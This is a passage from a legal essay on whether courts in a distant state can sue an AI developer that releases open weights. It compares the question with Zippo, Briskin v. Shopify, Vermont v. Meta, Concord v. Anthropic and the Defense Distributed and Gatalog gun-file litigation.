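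Being unpaid would not have protected the developers, because Birss based the possible duties on the power they had taken on, and a volunteer who holds the password has as much power as an employee who holds it. A volunteer could presumably end the duty by giving up the password. But the lawsuit lasted about three years, and even a defendant who eventually recovers legal costs has to find lawyers and gather evidence in the meantime.

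### An injured person in England

Suppose the neighbour and the attacker both live in Leeds. The damage gateway would be easy to satisfy. In *FS Cairo v Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court even let a woman injured in a car crash in Egypt rely on the pain and loss she later suffered in England. England would also be the natural place for the trial, since the victim, the attacker and the witnesses would all be there. The Oregon company would have to argue mainly that the claim raises no serious issue.

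*Tulip* would help the neighbour there by making a judge reluctant to dismiss a new kind of claim early. But in a long line of cases, English courts have usually refused to hold a careless defendant responsible for harm that a third party does deliberately. The company would argue that this law is settled enough to apply without a trial. The neighbour would answer that no court has tested it on a developer that released a powerful model with safeguards that strangers could remove.

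The neighbour could borrow little of Tulip's argument about duty. Unlike the bitcoin owners, who had some relationship with the people maintaining the software, the neighbour had none with the company. The company also has less control over copies people have already downloaded. On Tulip's account, if someone running part of a bitcoin network ignores an update, the rest of the network soon stops accepting their work. An old copy of a model on a home computer keeps working even if its user ignores every later version. A court could order the company to publish a safer model, but the man in Leeds would not have to download it. The neighbour would therefore have to argue that the company was careless when it released the weights, a claim that does not depend on any power the company kept afterwards.

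## Online services with users in a state: Shopify, 3Commas and Instagram

A company that runs an online service keeps dealing with its users after they sign up. Its computers answer every request, and it usually holds each user's account details and knows roughly where the user is. American courts have become more willing to count these dealings as contacts with the user's state. Many developers of open-weight models also sell online access to the same models, so someone harmed by a free copy may try to use the developer's dealings with paying customers to establish jurisdiction.

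### The sliding scale

For years, many judges deciding whether a website's owner could be sued in their state began with *Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997). The Pennsylvania maker of Zippo lighters sued a Californian internet news service for using the name. The service had no office or staff in Pennsylvania, but about 3,000 people there had paid to subscribe, roughly 2 percent of its customers. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that the case could proceed there and proposed a scale for sorting websites. Companies can be sued in a state if their contracts with people there involve "knowing and repeated transmission of computer files". A passive site, which only posts information, does not expose its owner to suit there. For sites in between, a court would consider how much information the site and its users exchange and how commercial the exchange is.

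In *Neogen v. Neo Gen Screening* (2002), the Sixth Circuit drew on the *Zippo* sliding scale and held that a company's website can amount to purposeful availment if it is interactive enough to show that the company specifically intended to deal with people in the state.

The scale made sense when many websites did little more than display information. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed in a Vermont lawsuit over Instagram, traces the scale's decline. The Fourth Circuit remarked in 2020 that a website with no interactivity at all had become "extraordinarily rare". The Fifth Circuit now treats interactivity as only a preliminary question, and the Eleventh has refused to apply the scale. Interactivity also fails to connect a company with any particular state, since a site that lets customers chat with staff is equally interactive everywhere. Federal judges in New York still use the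 scale for the narrower purpose of helping to decide whether an online company does business there under the state's long-arm statute, as Judge Failla noted in the Southern District of New York's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

A download page for weights is hard to place on the *Zippo* scale. It is nearly passive, because it describes a model and visitors need not send anything back. But its whole purpose is to transmit computer files repeatedly, which sounds like the end of the scale where jurisdiction is certain. The developer's best answer is that the *Zippo* judge was describing paid subscriptions, and that a free licence is a much more limited contract.

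### A cookie on a Californian's phone

In June 2019 Brandon Briskin used his iPhone in California to buy athletic wear from a Californian clothing brand. The payment form carried the brand's name, but it came from Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops and payments for merchants. Briskin says Shopify also put cookies, small files that let a company recognise a returning device, on his phone without telling him. Shopify could use them to follow him across more than a million websites. He sued in a federal court in California under the state's privacy laws, accusing Shopify of building a profile of him from the data and selling it.

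Shopify replied that it treated every state alike and that only 8 percent of its merchants were in California. The trial judge and a panel of three appeal judges agreed that California had no jurisdiction. The panel followed earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that required "differential targeting", meaning that a state had jurisdiction over an online company only if the company gave that state some special attention over other places.

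The full Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling on 21 April 2025 in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), with ten of eleven judges in favour. Judge Wardlaw reasoned that requiring differential targeting would let a company direct its business at all fifty states and escape specific jurisdiction in every one of them. She compared Shopify to someone who tricks his way into a Californian's home and copies personal papers to sell, whom a Californian could clearly sue in California.

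Wardlaw's opinion relied mainly on Shopify's concession that its technology allowed it to know Briskin's phone was in California when it installed the cookies, and on Briskin's allegation that Shopify made money from the data. She distinguished *Walden*, the airport seizure case, because the officer there had sent nothing into Nevada, while Shopify had placed its own software on phones in California. She kept the older rule that a plaintiff needs "something more" than a website that people in the state can open.

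Wardlaw also overruled the passages in *Doe v. WebGroup*, the case about the two Czech pornography companies, that required a special focus on the forum, but she left the result standing. Contracts with American delivery networks are therefore still good evidence that a company aimed at the United States, but a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit no longer has to show that the company favoured the forum over other places.

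Judge Callahan, the only dissenter, thought the majority had made jurisdiction depend on where Briskin was. She imagined him browsing one of Shopify's shops while driving around Lake Tahoe, pressing the payment button in Nevada, and then looking up Oregon wines as he crossed into Oregon. She wrote that under the majority's reasoning, California, Nevada and Oregon could probably all hear his claim, although Shopify would have behaved identically in each state. In her view, jurisdiction would no longer require a company to expressly aim at a state, and a company would have to "expressly avoid" the state to escape it. Companies could do this by geoblocking (refusing users based on their location), which she worried would discourage online activity. Wardlaw answered that the driving example missed the point, because Shopify knew where the phone was when it committed the alleged wrong.

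Goldman, the law professor who found the Armslist ruling baffling, has taught the Shopify case and calls it "absolutely unteachable". In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, he says there were questions he could not answer in class, including whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere, and how Shopify could avoid being sued in California at all. The second question is a fair criticism. A company can obey Wardlaw's rule by learning less about its users or by blocking a state, and it isn't obvious that courts should encourage either.

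*Briskin* does not bind Tennessee's courts, so suppose that the neighbour and his attacker live in California. The Oregon company would have a decent defence, because it put nothing on anyone's device and receives no data from downloaders' computers. The neighbour could show knowledge fairly easily, because Wardlaw accepts constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known. A firm with half a million downloads should know that thousands of them come from California. But the neighbour would struggle to show that the company made money from those downloaders.

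*Herbal Brands v. Photoplaza* (2023), which Wardlaw relied on, raises a similar obstacle. The Ninth Circuit held that a company selling goods through an Amazon storefront could be sued in Arizona, where it had shipped some of them, which is one answer to Justice Breyer's question about Amazon sellers. But the court required sales in the regular course of business and some control over where the goods ended up. Someone who uploads free weights has neither, unless they screen the people who download them.

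Judge Collins, who agreed with the result in *Briskin*, offered a theory that sounds worse for AI developers. He saw the case as one of "automated torts". When software does something unlawful inside a state, he wrote, its makers have acted there, provided that they intended it to reach the state and to work in that way. A model is software, and the Oregon company wanted people to run its model in every state. But Collins limited his theory to systems operating as their makers intended, and a model that a stranger has stripped of its safeguards is operating as the stranger intended, not as the company did.

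### An Estonian company and its customers

The Ninth Circuit applied *Briskin* to a foreign developer on 2 March 2026. 3Commas, an Estonian company, sells software for trading cryptocurrency. Customers who blamed it for a data breach sued in California, and a trial judge dismissed the case before *Briskin* came out. Two of three appeal judges revived it in the Ninth Circuit's *Charles Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. They counted these contacts:

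- 3Commas sold service plans to people in California.
- It could see users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection and often give away its rough location. It also charged value added tax according to the customer's location.
- It had a contract with Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that helped keep its website available. The contract provided for California law and California courts.
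- Its privacy policy had a section on Californians' privacy rights and did not mention any other place's legal requirements.

The majority also thought the Cloudflare contract weakened the company's objection to the burden of defending itself in California, because the company had agreed to litigate against Cloudflare there.

Judge Miller dissented. He accepted that three of the plaintiffs lived in California, but said they had not alleged that 3Commas knew this. They did not claim to have given the company a billing address, paid California tax, or even connected from a California IP address. He considered the privacy policy weak evidence because most online businesses' policies have a section on California law, as well as one on European law. He also thought the plaintiffs had not shown that their claims were related to the Cloudflare contract. He would have let them amend their complaint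 to add more facts.

Miller seems right about relatedness. The majority dealt with it in half a sentence, and a contract to keep a website running has little to do with a data breach. It would have even less to do with an assault committed using a downloaded model. But if other judges adopt the majority's approach, an AI developer's ordinary paperwork will matter more. A firm selling hosted access has to collect sales tax in many states, so it must record where its customers are. It has no such records for its free weights unless it buys the hosting service's logs.

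### Instagram in Vermont

Instagram is free to use but makes money for Meta. Vermont sued Meta in October 2023 under the state's consumer protection law, accusing it of designing Instagram to be addictive to teenagers and of misleading the public about the harm. Meta, which has no offices or staff in Vermont according to its petition, asked the state's courts to dismiss the case.

On 29 August 2025, in *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the Vermont Supreme Court refused to dismiss the state's suit for lack of personal jurisdiction. At that stage it had to take the state's allegations as true. The state alleged that more than 40,000 Vermonters aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month, and at least 29,000 used it every day. Each had agreed to let Meta collect personal information in exchange for the service. Meta sold advertising to Vermont businesses that wanted to reach Vermonters,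 including teenagers. In 2017 it studied its teenage users state by state and found that Instagram had spread further among teenagers in Vermont than in any other state, but that they spent less time on it than teenagers in several others. Meta concluded that it needed features to make teenagers more engaged, and it looked more closely at cities in four states, including Vermont.

Justice Carroll compared this to *Keeton*. Like Hustler in New Hampshire, Meta had exploited a local market, and it did not matter that Meta did the same everywhere else. She did not apply the effects test, because Vermont had shown purposeful availment under the ordinary analysis.

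It was harder to decide whether the lawsuit was related to Meta's contacts with Vermont. Meta argued that the advertisements, the user agreements and the 2017 study had nothing to do with the lawsuit because the state did not complain about them. Carroll replied that the state was challenging the way Meta made its money. Advertising revenue gave Meta a reason to keep Vermont's teenagers on the app, and the state alleged that Meta's efforts to do so caused the harm.

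Meta challenged this "business model" reasoning at the US Supreme Court in January 2026. It argued that practically every popular website sells advertising and so has the same motive to attract users. If a profit motive were enough to connect a claim to a state, Meta argued, companies like it would face something close to general jurisdiction in all fifty states. It cited *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, in which the company's large sales in California did not give the state's courts jurisdiction over claims by patients from other states.

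The comparison is weak, because those patients had bought and taken the drug elsewhere, while the Vermont teenagers used Instagram in Vermont. Meta's stronger argument was that courts disagree. In suits against TikTok, the supreme courts of Nevada and Iowa have reasoned much as Vermont's did, while the Third, Fifth and Tenth Circuits have refused to rely on a company's general way of earning money.

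The Court declined to hear the case in May 2026 in a brief, unexplained order (Fortune, 2026). The lawsuit was one of a coordinated series by 42 state attorneys general, according to Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026), so Meta was already partly in the position it had warned about, facing suits everywhere.

A developer that only posts weights has few contacts of this kind. People who download its model may accept a licence, but they do not provide their data in exchange, and no one sells Nashville shops advertising aimed at them. The developer would look more like Meta if it required downloaders to register and then studied the Tennessee records to learn how to increase use there.

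### Two suits against closed AI services

Courts have also begun to rule on jurisdiction over companies that keep their models on their own servers. One of the earliest rulings came from a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, where eight music publishers sued Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, in October 2023. They alleged that Anthropic copied song lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users. Only one of the publishers, Concord, had its main office in the state.

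In *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (opinion on FindLaw), the plaintiffs lost on personal jurisdiction even though they pointed to many contacts between Anthropic and Tennessee. Tennesseans could open free or paid Claude accounts by giving a name, an email address and a phone number. Anthropic had allegedly sold three Tennessee companies access to Claude for use in their own software. Three of its 261 employees, including its head of product, worked from homes in Tennessee. Anthropic had also trained Claude to answer questions about Nashville hot chicken.

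Judge Crenshaw held that none of this was expressly aimed at Tennessee. He applied the effects test because copyright infringement counts as an intentional tort. The three employees had chosen where to live, and Anthropic had merely allowed it. The head of product had promoted Claude on social media, but his posts never mentioned Tennessee. The publishers relied on an older case in which a contract with an Ohio resident had been enough for jurisdiction in Ohio, but Crenshaw answered that the suit there was over the contract itself. He transferred the publishers' case to a federal court in northern California instead of dismissing it, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports.

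The New York court reached the opposite result. The publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, another San Francisco company, whose "answer engine" retrieves articles and uses a language model to write replies from them. Perplexity argued that the claims had no sufficient connection with its business in New York. Judge Failla rejected that argument for every claim on 21 August 2025. MLex's *Perplexity AI fails to escape US copyright claims* (2025) quotes her as weighing "the quality of those contacts" as well as their number. She also found that fairness favoured the publishers, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025).

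Perplexity had a much more conventional presence in New York than Anthropic had in Tennessee. It had registered to do business there and rented an office whose staff included a co-founder. The publishers alleged that the New York staff sold the product to local customers and worked on the technology that took the publishers' articles. Perplexity also gave students non-cash rewards for promoting it on New York campuses, and had a web page inviting people to "Discover New York with Perplexity".

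The local staff's work probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic said that its Tennessee employees had no responsibility for training or selling Claude. In a footnote to its petition, Meta said that it had not contested jurisdiction in several nearly identical cases, because the complaints plausibly alleged that employees in those states worked on the safety issues in dispute. So the neighbour has a much better case if the Oregon company's one employee in Tennessee is the engineer who designed the model's safeguards than if she is an accountant.

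*Concord* still hurts the neighbour's case, because the Oregon company with three Tennessee insurers as customers closely resembles Anthropic. He can distinguish it in two ways. He would probably sue for negligence, which does not require express aiming, and he was injured in Tennessee, whereas Anthropic had trained its model elsewhere. *Concord* is also a ruling by a single federal trial judge, which would not bind a Tennessee state court.

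### Selling the model as well as giving it away

Developers earn money from open models in several ways, which a court could treat differently. Besides selling hosted access, a company may sell support to customers who run the weights on their own machines, or let cloud companies offer the model.

| | Free weights only | Free weights and hosted access | Free weights and support for customers' own copies |
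|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer knows about users in the state | Little, unless it buys download logs | Accounts, payments and use | Named customers and how they installed the model |
| Income from the state | None | Fees | Fees |
| Who runs the model | The user | The developer | The customer |
| Proof of purposeful availment | Weak | Good if sales are regular | Good if sales are regular |

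If the Tennessee man had used the hosted version to plan his attack, the company would have taken his money and answered his requests on its own machines, perhaps knowing that he was in Tennessee. Under *Briskin* or the Vermont decision, that would very likely be enough for personal jurisdiction, although the company could still cite *Concord*.

In the actual hypothetical he used the stranger's altered copy, so the dispute moves to whether the claim relates to the paid service.

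The Third Circuit's *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024) helps the company. Papa Johns had about 85 restaurants in Pennsylvania and advertised there. A customer complained that code on its website had secretly recorded his visit. The judges called the question close, but held that the restaurants and advertising were not related to his claim, partly because he had alleged no facts showing that Papa Johns promoted its website in Pennsylvania. The company would argue that its hosted service is likewise unrelated to the neighbour's claim. The neighbour would have a stronger reply if the company had told its Tennessee customers to download the free version and experiment at home, because the customer in *Hasson* had not alleged that kind of promotion.

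The Fifth Circuit was stricter in *Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com* (2021), a libel case in which it found no jurisdiction in Texas. HuffPost had shown Texans targeted ads, but the court considered the site's source of revenue "beside the point" because the ads had not caused the libel.

The Fourth Circuit's *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2020), which the Vermont Supreme Court followed, may look like the neighbour's best precedent because it involved free downloads, but the defendant made money from the visits he was sued over. He ran two websites from Russia, where people could copy music without paying. He had never been to the United States, but about 500,000 people in Virginia had visited the sites, and he sold advertising space that brokers filled according to visitors' locations. Virginia could therefore hear the record companies' claims. The Oregon company makes nothing from a free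 download in Tennessee, and its income there comes from other people using a different service.

The neighbour could try to close that gap with Vermont's reasoning, arguing that the company gave the weights away to win paying customers and, in its hurry to do so, released them with flimsy safeguards. His claim, like Vermont's, would then be about the business model itself. The argument has some force where the company's own documents describe free releases as a way to recruit customers, and a court might let him look for such documents before ruling.

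But Meta's objection is much stronger here than it was in Vermont. Almost any careless company can be accused of hurrying for money, and if that were enough, the relatedness requirement would hardly limit jurisdiction. In the Vermont case, the teenagers who brought in the revenue were also the people the product allegedly harmed, whereas here neither the neighbour nor his attacker had ever been the company's customer. A court that took the argument seriously would probably want evidence that free downloads in Tennessee had led to sales there, so that the two formed one local business.

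The Ninth Circuit's test in *Yamashita v. LG Chem* (2023), which Wardlaw also used in *Briskin*, gives a more workable answer. Under it, an injury relates to a company's contacts with a state if those contacts tend to cause similar injuries. Selling hosted access does not tend to put altered copies into circulation, because customers never receive the weights and the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. But every sale of support for customers' own copies helps put the same file on a machine in Tennessee, outside the company's control, where someone can remove its safeguards or copy it. On this view, support contracts create the greater jurisdictional risk for the company, although hosted access gives it far more contact with its users.

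The two services would be harder to separate under the same-product reasoning in *Ford*, since both are arguably part of a Tennessee market for the model that caused the harm. The company could answer that its hosted customers buy replies from a model they cannot alter.

Income from unrelated products should not count on any of these views. Meta sells Instagram advertising to businesses across the United States and gives away the weights of Muse Spark Open. Under *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, someone hurt by an altered copy of that model could not rely on the advertising sales alone to establish jurisdiction. The victim would need a more closely related contact, such as Meta selling services in the state that are built on the same model.

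Cloud access through other companies, such as the firms that run Muse Spark Open, falls in between. If a firm has customers in Tennessee and pays the developer nothing, those customers are the firm's contacts with the state, not the developer's. A developer that takes a share of each sale is closer to Patterson, who sold his programs through CompuServe. Even then, the sales would connect the developer to Tennessee through hosted use, and the neighbour would still have to link those sales to a copy that came from a stranger's page.

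## Gun files: New Jersey against Defense Distributed and California against Gatalog

Unlike Shopify and Meta, which deal with people in a state every day, someone who only posts free files has no such dealings. The closest American precedents for that kind of release concern computer files for making guns at home. The publisher works in one state and gives the files away online. The files become dangerous when a stranger in another state makes a weapon from one, and by then the publisher can't get the file back. Open weights can lead to injury in the same way.

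The officials in the gun cases have easier cases than the Tennessee neighbour, for two reasons. A gun file has one obvious practical use, while a general-purpose model has thousands. The officials also rely mostly on statutes that ban the distribution itself, so they need not trace any injury to a particular file. If a state cannot establish jurisdiction over the publisher of gun files, the neighbour has little hope against the Oregon company, but a win for the state would help him only in part.

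### New Jersey's letter

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, published its first gun files in 2012 and 2013. It stopped when the US State Department warned that it might be breaking export rules, then settled with the department and prepared to resume in the summer of 2018. That July, New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, wrote to the company, telling it to stop publishing files "for use by New Jersey residents" by 1 August or face legal action, according to the Third Circuit's opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Flores and Blackman, 2026). New Jersey had no statute on gun files at the time, so Grewal relied on public nuisance and negligence, the latter being the claim the neighbour would most likely bring. He also urged the company's internet providers to drop it.

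The company kept the files off its website and mailed them to buyers on USB drives and memory cards. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files, free or for money, to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence. At the signing ceremony Grewal warned those still trying to release the files that "we will come after you". Since 2020 the company has offered files online again, but it screens out visitors in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. It therefore avoids the contact with the state that New Jersey would most want to prove in a lawsuit.

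### Texas's power over the attorney general

In July 2018, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Grewal in federal court in Texas, arguing that his letter violated the First Amendment. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Grewal in January 2019 for lack of personal jurisdiction. The Fifth Circuit reversed in *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), holding that he had purposefully directed his enforcement campaign at Texas.

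That ruling concerned Texas's power over a New Jersey official. The publisher had sued in its home state, and the judges looked at what Grewal had done towards Texas. They did not decide where people can sue the publisher of a dangerous file, including whether New Jersey's courts had power over the company.

The ruling has limits even for attorneys general. In *Stroman Realty v. Wercinski* (2008), the same court refused to let a Texas company sue an Arizona official in Texas after she ordered it to stop dealing in Arizona property without a licence. The judges in *Grewal* distinguished that case because they thought Grewal had tried to stop Defense Distributed from publishing at all, not just to keep its files out of New Jersey.

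If Tennessee's attorney general wrote to the Oregon company demanding that it withdraw its model everywhere, the company might be able to sue the attorney general in Oregon under *Grewal*, though Oregon's courts would not have to follow a Fifth Circuit decision. The letter would not give Tennessee's courts power over the company, because sending it was the attorney general's act, not the company's. A letter is also much better evidence of aiming at a state than an upload. Grewal chose a recipient he knew was in Texas, whereas a developer who posts weights chooses no recipient.

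### One lawsuit, two appeals courts

Defense Distributed won on jurisdiction, but a federal court that has power over a defendant may still transfer the case to another federal court for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. In April 2021 the Texas trial judge separated the claims against New Jersey's attorney general from the rest of the lawsuit and sent them to New Jersey. Defense Distributed appealed the next day but did not ask the court to pause the transfer, so the New Jersey court opened its own case.

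Two of three Fifth Circuit judges then held, in *Defense Distributed v. Bruck* (2022), that the transfer had been a clear abuse of discretion. They accepted that they could not order a court in another circuit to return the case, so they told the Texas judge to request it. The New Jersey court refused three times. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the refusal. Judge Krause reasoned that the Fifth Circuit's ruling belonged to a separate case once the claims had moved, and that courtesy between courts did not oblige the New Jersey court to comply. She also saw nothing wrong with hearing a challenge to a New Jersey statute in New Jersey, where the federal judge could refer questions of state law to the state's highest court.

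The dispute shows that a publisher may gain little by establishing that it can sue in its home state. More than eight years after Grewal's letter, neither appeals court has decided whether New Jersey may punish a Texas company for posting these files. The fight over transfer did not settle New Jersey's power over the company either, because Defense Distributed had already accepted the jurisdiction of a court there by filing a second suit after the Texas judge dismissed Grewal.

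### When code counts as speech

The Third Circuit had never decided when the First Amendment covers computer code, but two other circuits had held that it can. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned the DVD-unlocking program that Pavlovich's project had posted, the Second Circuit also treated code as speech. But it upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it conveyed to readers.

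Krause would not presume that code is speech, because code is "inherently functional". Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she observed that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She told courts to examine five things about the code in front of them:

- its technical nature, for instance whether it is source code or object code, the version that machines read
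- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what it is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed's complaint failed because it listed types of file without explaining what they conveyed or how people used them. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, and it had declined. The Third Circuit therefore held only that the company had not alleged enough to bring gun files within the First Amendment, not that such files fall outside it.

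Weights would probably do worse than gun files under this test. A person who opens a digital model of a gun part can study or admire its shape, but a weights file contains billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read as text. A developer's best argument would be that researchers examine released weights to learn how models work, and that it publishes them for that purpose alongside a paper. That argument suits a university better than a company that advertises its model as a coding assistant. The Oregon company might hope for a friendlier rule in Tennessee, which is in the Sixth Circuit, but that court's decision in *Junger* protected source code because people read it.

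Flores and Blackman want the US Supreme Court to adopt *Junger*. They accept that what code can do may justify regulating it, but argue that judges should consider this only after recognising the code as speech. They also want the Court to decide who was right about the transfer. The Supreme Court's docket page for case No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), lists the petition as filed on 10 August. New Jersey waived its right to respond, the Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. Its request means that at least one justice wanted to know more, but the Court turns down most petitions even after requesting a response.

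A victory for Defense Distributed would not protect publishers from lawsuits in distant states, because the Supreme Court refused in *Calder* and *Keeton* to let First Amendment concerns affect the test for personal jurisdiction.

### California's suit against Gatalog

California's case raises the question that the Texas litigation never reached, because here the state is suing the publishers in its own courts. In the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 6 February 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the city attorney, David Chiu, accuse Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, two companies based in Orlando, Florida, of distributing more than 150 designs for guns and banned accessories. The officials are also suing three men who run the companies or help run them: Alexander Holladay, Matthew Larosiere and John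 Elik. The defendants' websites link to a separate file-sharing service, which supplies the downloads much as Hugging Face supplies weights. California has not sued that service.

California relies on three statutes. Section 3273.61 of its Civil Code lets officials sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to a person in California who lacks a federal manufacturer's licence and is not otherwise exempt. Section 3273.625 covers anyone who knowingly, willfully or recklessly causes, promotes or assists unlawful gun-making. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows further penalties for unlawful business practices. California seeks $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either gun statute and $2,500 for each act of unfair competition, plus a court order requiring the defendants to stop.

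On jurisdiction, the complaint contains these alleged contacts with California:

- The defendants distributed free files into the state. Nothing on the download pages kept Californians out or asked for a manufacturer's licence.
- They offered one design advertised as complying with California law, with instructions saying that the project aimed to give Californians a legal way to make the gun. The state says that making it without a licence is illegal.
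- They sold stickers mocking a California bill on gun-making machines and the state's ten-round limit on magazines.
- CTRLPew's terms of service told Californian users to take complaints to the state's Department of Consumer Affairs.
- They asked for donations and accepted some from California.

The state also describes commissions on equipment sales and a parts business that Holladay and Larosiere run, but does not connect either to a buyer in California. It gives no figures for Californian downloads, sticker sales or donors. These gaps matter because *Pavlovich* binds the San Francisco court. The student who won that case had also given a program away, but his site sold nothing and addressed nobody in California. The officials seem to have drafted their complaint with that difference in mind.

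### The state's own download

The only downloads in California that the complaint describes are the state's own. An analyst in the attorney general's office visited the pages in June 2024, March 2025 and January 2026, using a California internet address, and downloaded all the available files, more than 240 of them on the last visit. State employees then made a working handgun from one of the designs.

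The exercise is good evidence that the files work and that nothing stops Californians from getting them, but much weaker evidence that the defendants aimed at California, because the state created the contact itself. In *Millennium Enterprises v. Millennium Music* (1999), an Oregon federal court refused to count a South Carolina record shop's only Oregon sale, which the plaintiff's lawyers had prompted. If the Tennessee neighbour's lawyer downloaded the Oregon company's model in Nashville, that download would add just as little to the case for jurisdiction in Tennessee.

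California should be able to show relatedness easily, because it objects to the distribution itself. It need not show that anyone in the state was shot with a gun made from these files. It lists several Californian crimes involving home-made guns but traces none of them to the defendants. It does link one of their designs to the 2024 killing of the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, but that happened in New York. A wounded Californian suing the same defendants would have to show where the gun came from. According to CTRLPew, section 3273.61 also makes violators strictly liable for some injuries, so such a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

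### The counter-suit in Florida

On 11 February, five days after California sued, CTRLPew responded by suing Bonta and Chiu, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). CTRLPew and Holladay filed the suit in federal court in Orlando. They complained that California was applying its law to speech they had created and hosted entirely in Florida, AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026) reports.

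The suit copies Defense Distributed's strategy, and the plaintiffs cite *Grewal* to support the Florida court's power over the Californian officials. Flores and Blackman recount that on 27 February the Florida judge found the Third Circuit's test persuasive and denied temporary relief, because the plaintiffs had not supplied the facts needed to apply it. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 May, supplies many such facts. It calls the files "digital sculptures" that people rotate on a screen, search for hidden jokes and collect. Its main example is a model of a pistol frame covered in hearts, with a cartoon of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. It also adds three Florida plaintiffs who want the files for use in Florida, one of them a licensed gun manufacturer. Larosiere, a defendant in California, signed it as the plaintiffs' lawyer.

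In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs respond to California's evidence of targeting. They say that stickers and jokes about California's laws are political commentary, and that the line in the terms of service is standard wording that many websites use. They also say that they buy no advertising in California, have no office or agents there, and "do not contract with California users for the challenged works". That last denial does not cover stickers or donations. The plaintiffs do not specifically answer the most damaging allegation, about the design for Californians, and say only that their publications are not directed at any particular state.

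Neither court appears to have ruled on jurisdiction yet. California has asked its court for an early order to stop the distribution, and Holladay says he has stopped publishing new gun designs. A publisher with a decent jurisdictional defence may therefore stop publishing long before a judge considers that defence. The threat of penalties for each violation is probably a major reason to stop, and a developer facing only one injured person's claim would have less.

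### What the defence argued in Coast Runner

Defense Distributed has already made a fuller jurisdictional argument against California. The state sued it and two related Texas companies over the Coast Runner, a computer-controlled milling machine that California says people use to make untraceable guns. In Defense Distributed's *Notice of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the companies relied mainly on *Walden*, the airport seizure case, and argued that:

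- Californians who ordered through a website open to the whole world would be reaching out to Texas, and a defendant answers only for contacts that it creates itself.
- Any relationship would be with people who live in California and not with the state, which is the connection that *Walden* requires.
- The companies had not sold a single Coast Runner in the federal court's district, so the state was relying on sales that it expected to happen later.

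The argument about residents is the weakest. A company normally makes contact with a state by dealing with people there, and in *Keeton*, Hustler's contact with New Hampshire consisted of selling magazines to its residents. The claim that Californians reach out to Texas is stronger for free downloads than for machines that a seller has to ship. The companies made the argument ten months before the Ninth Circuit decided *Briskin*, which made it harder to win in federal courts in that circuit.

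The argument about future sales is stronger, and would help a developer who has announced a model but not released it. A state suing to stop the release could not rely on downloads that had not happened yet. It would need something the developer had already done in the state, such as testing the model with local customers. The developer loses this defence once the weights are online, and a court order against the developer cannot then retrieve the copies.

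The federal judge never heard the motion, because the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion to Remand* (2024) sent the case back to state court on 4 October, thirteen days before the hearing date. On 3 April 2025 a San Diego judge barred the companies from selling or marketing the machine in California while the case continues, according to *California v. Coast Runner*, a page by GIFFORDS Law Center, one of the organisations representing the state. A court needs jurisdiction to make such an order, but a defendant can lose its objection to jurisdiction by arguing other issues first, so the order is poor evidence of what the judge thought of the *Walden* argument.

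### State law beyond the state's borders

The Florida plaintiffs also argue that California may not regulate what they do in Florida, no matter which court hears the case. That argument concerns which state's law may apply, not personal jurisdiction.

The argument rests partly on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have long read it as also limiting state regulation of that trade. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), a case about a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighbouring states, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Publishers used that language against internet laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York blocked a state law against sending minors sexual material online. She reasoned that nobody could post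 on the web and be sure of keeping the material out of New York, so the state was in effect regulating the whole internet.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) removed much of the basis for that reasoning. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even if the farm was in another state. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that the language in *Healy* concerned laws that favoured local businesses over outsiders, and that many ordinary state laws, including tort law, affect what people do elsewhere. The producers also lost, by five votes to four, on their argument that the law's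 burden on trade outweighed its benefits.

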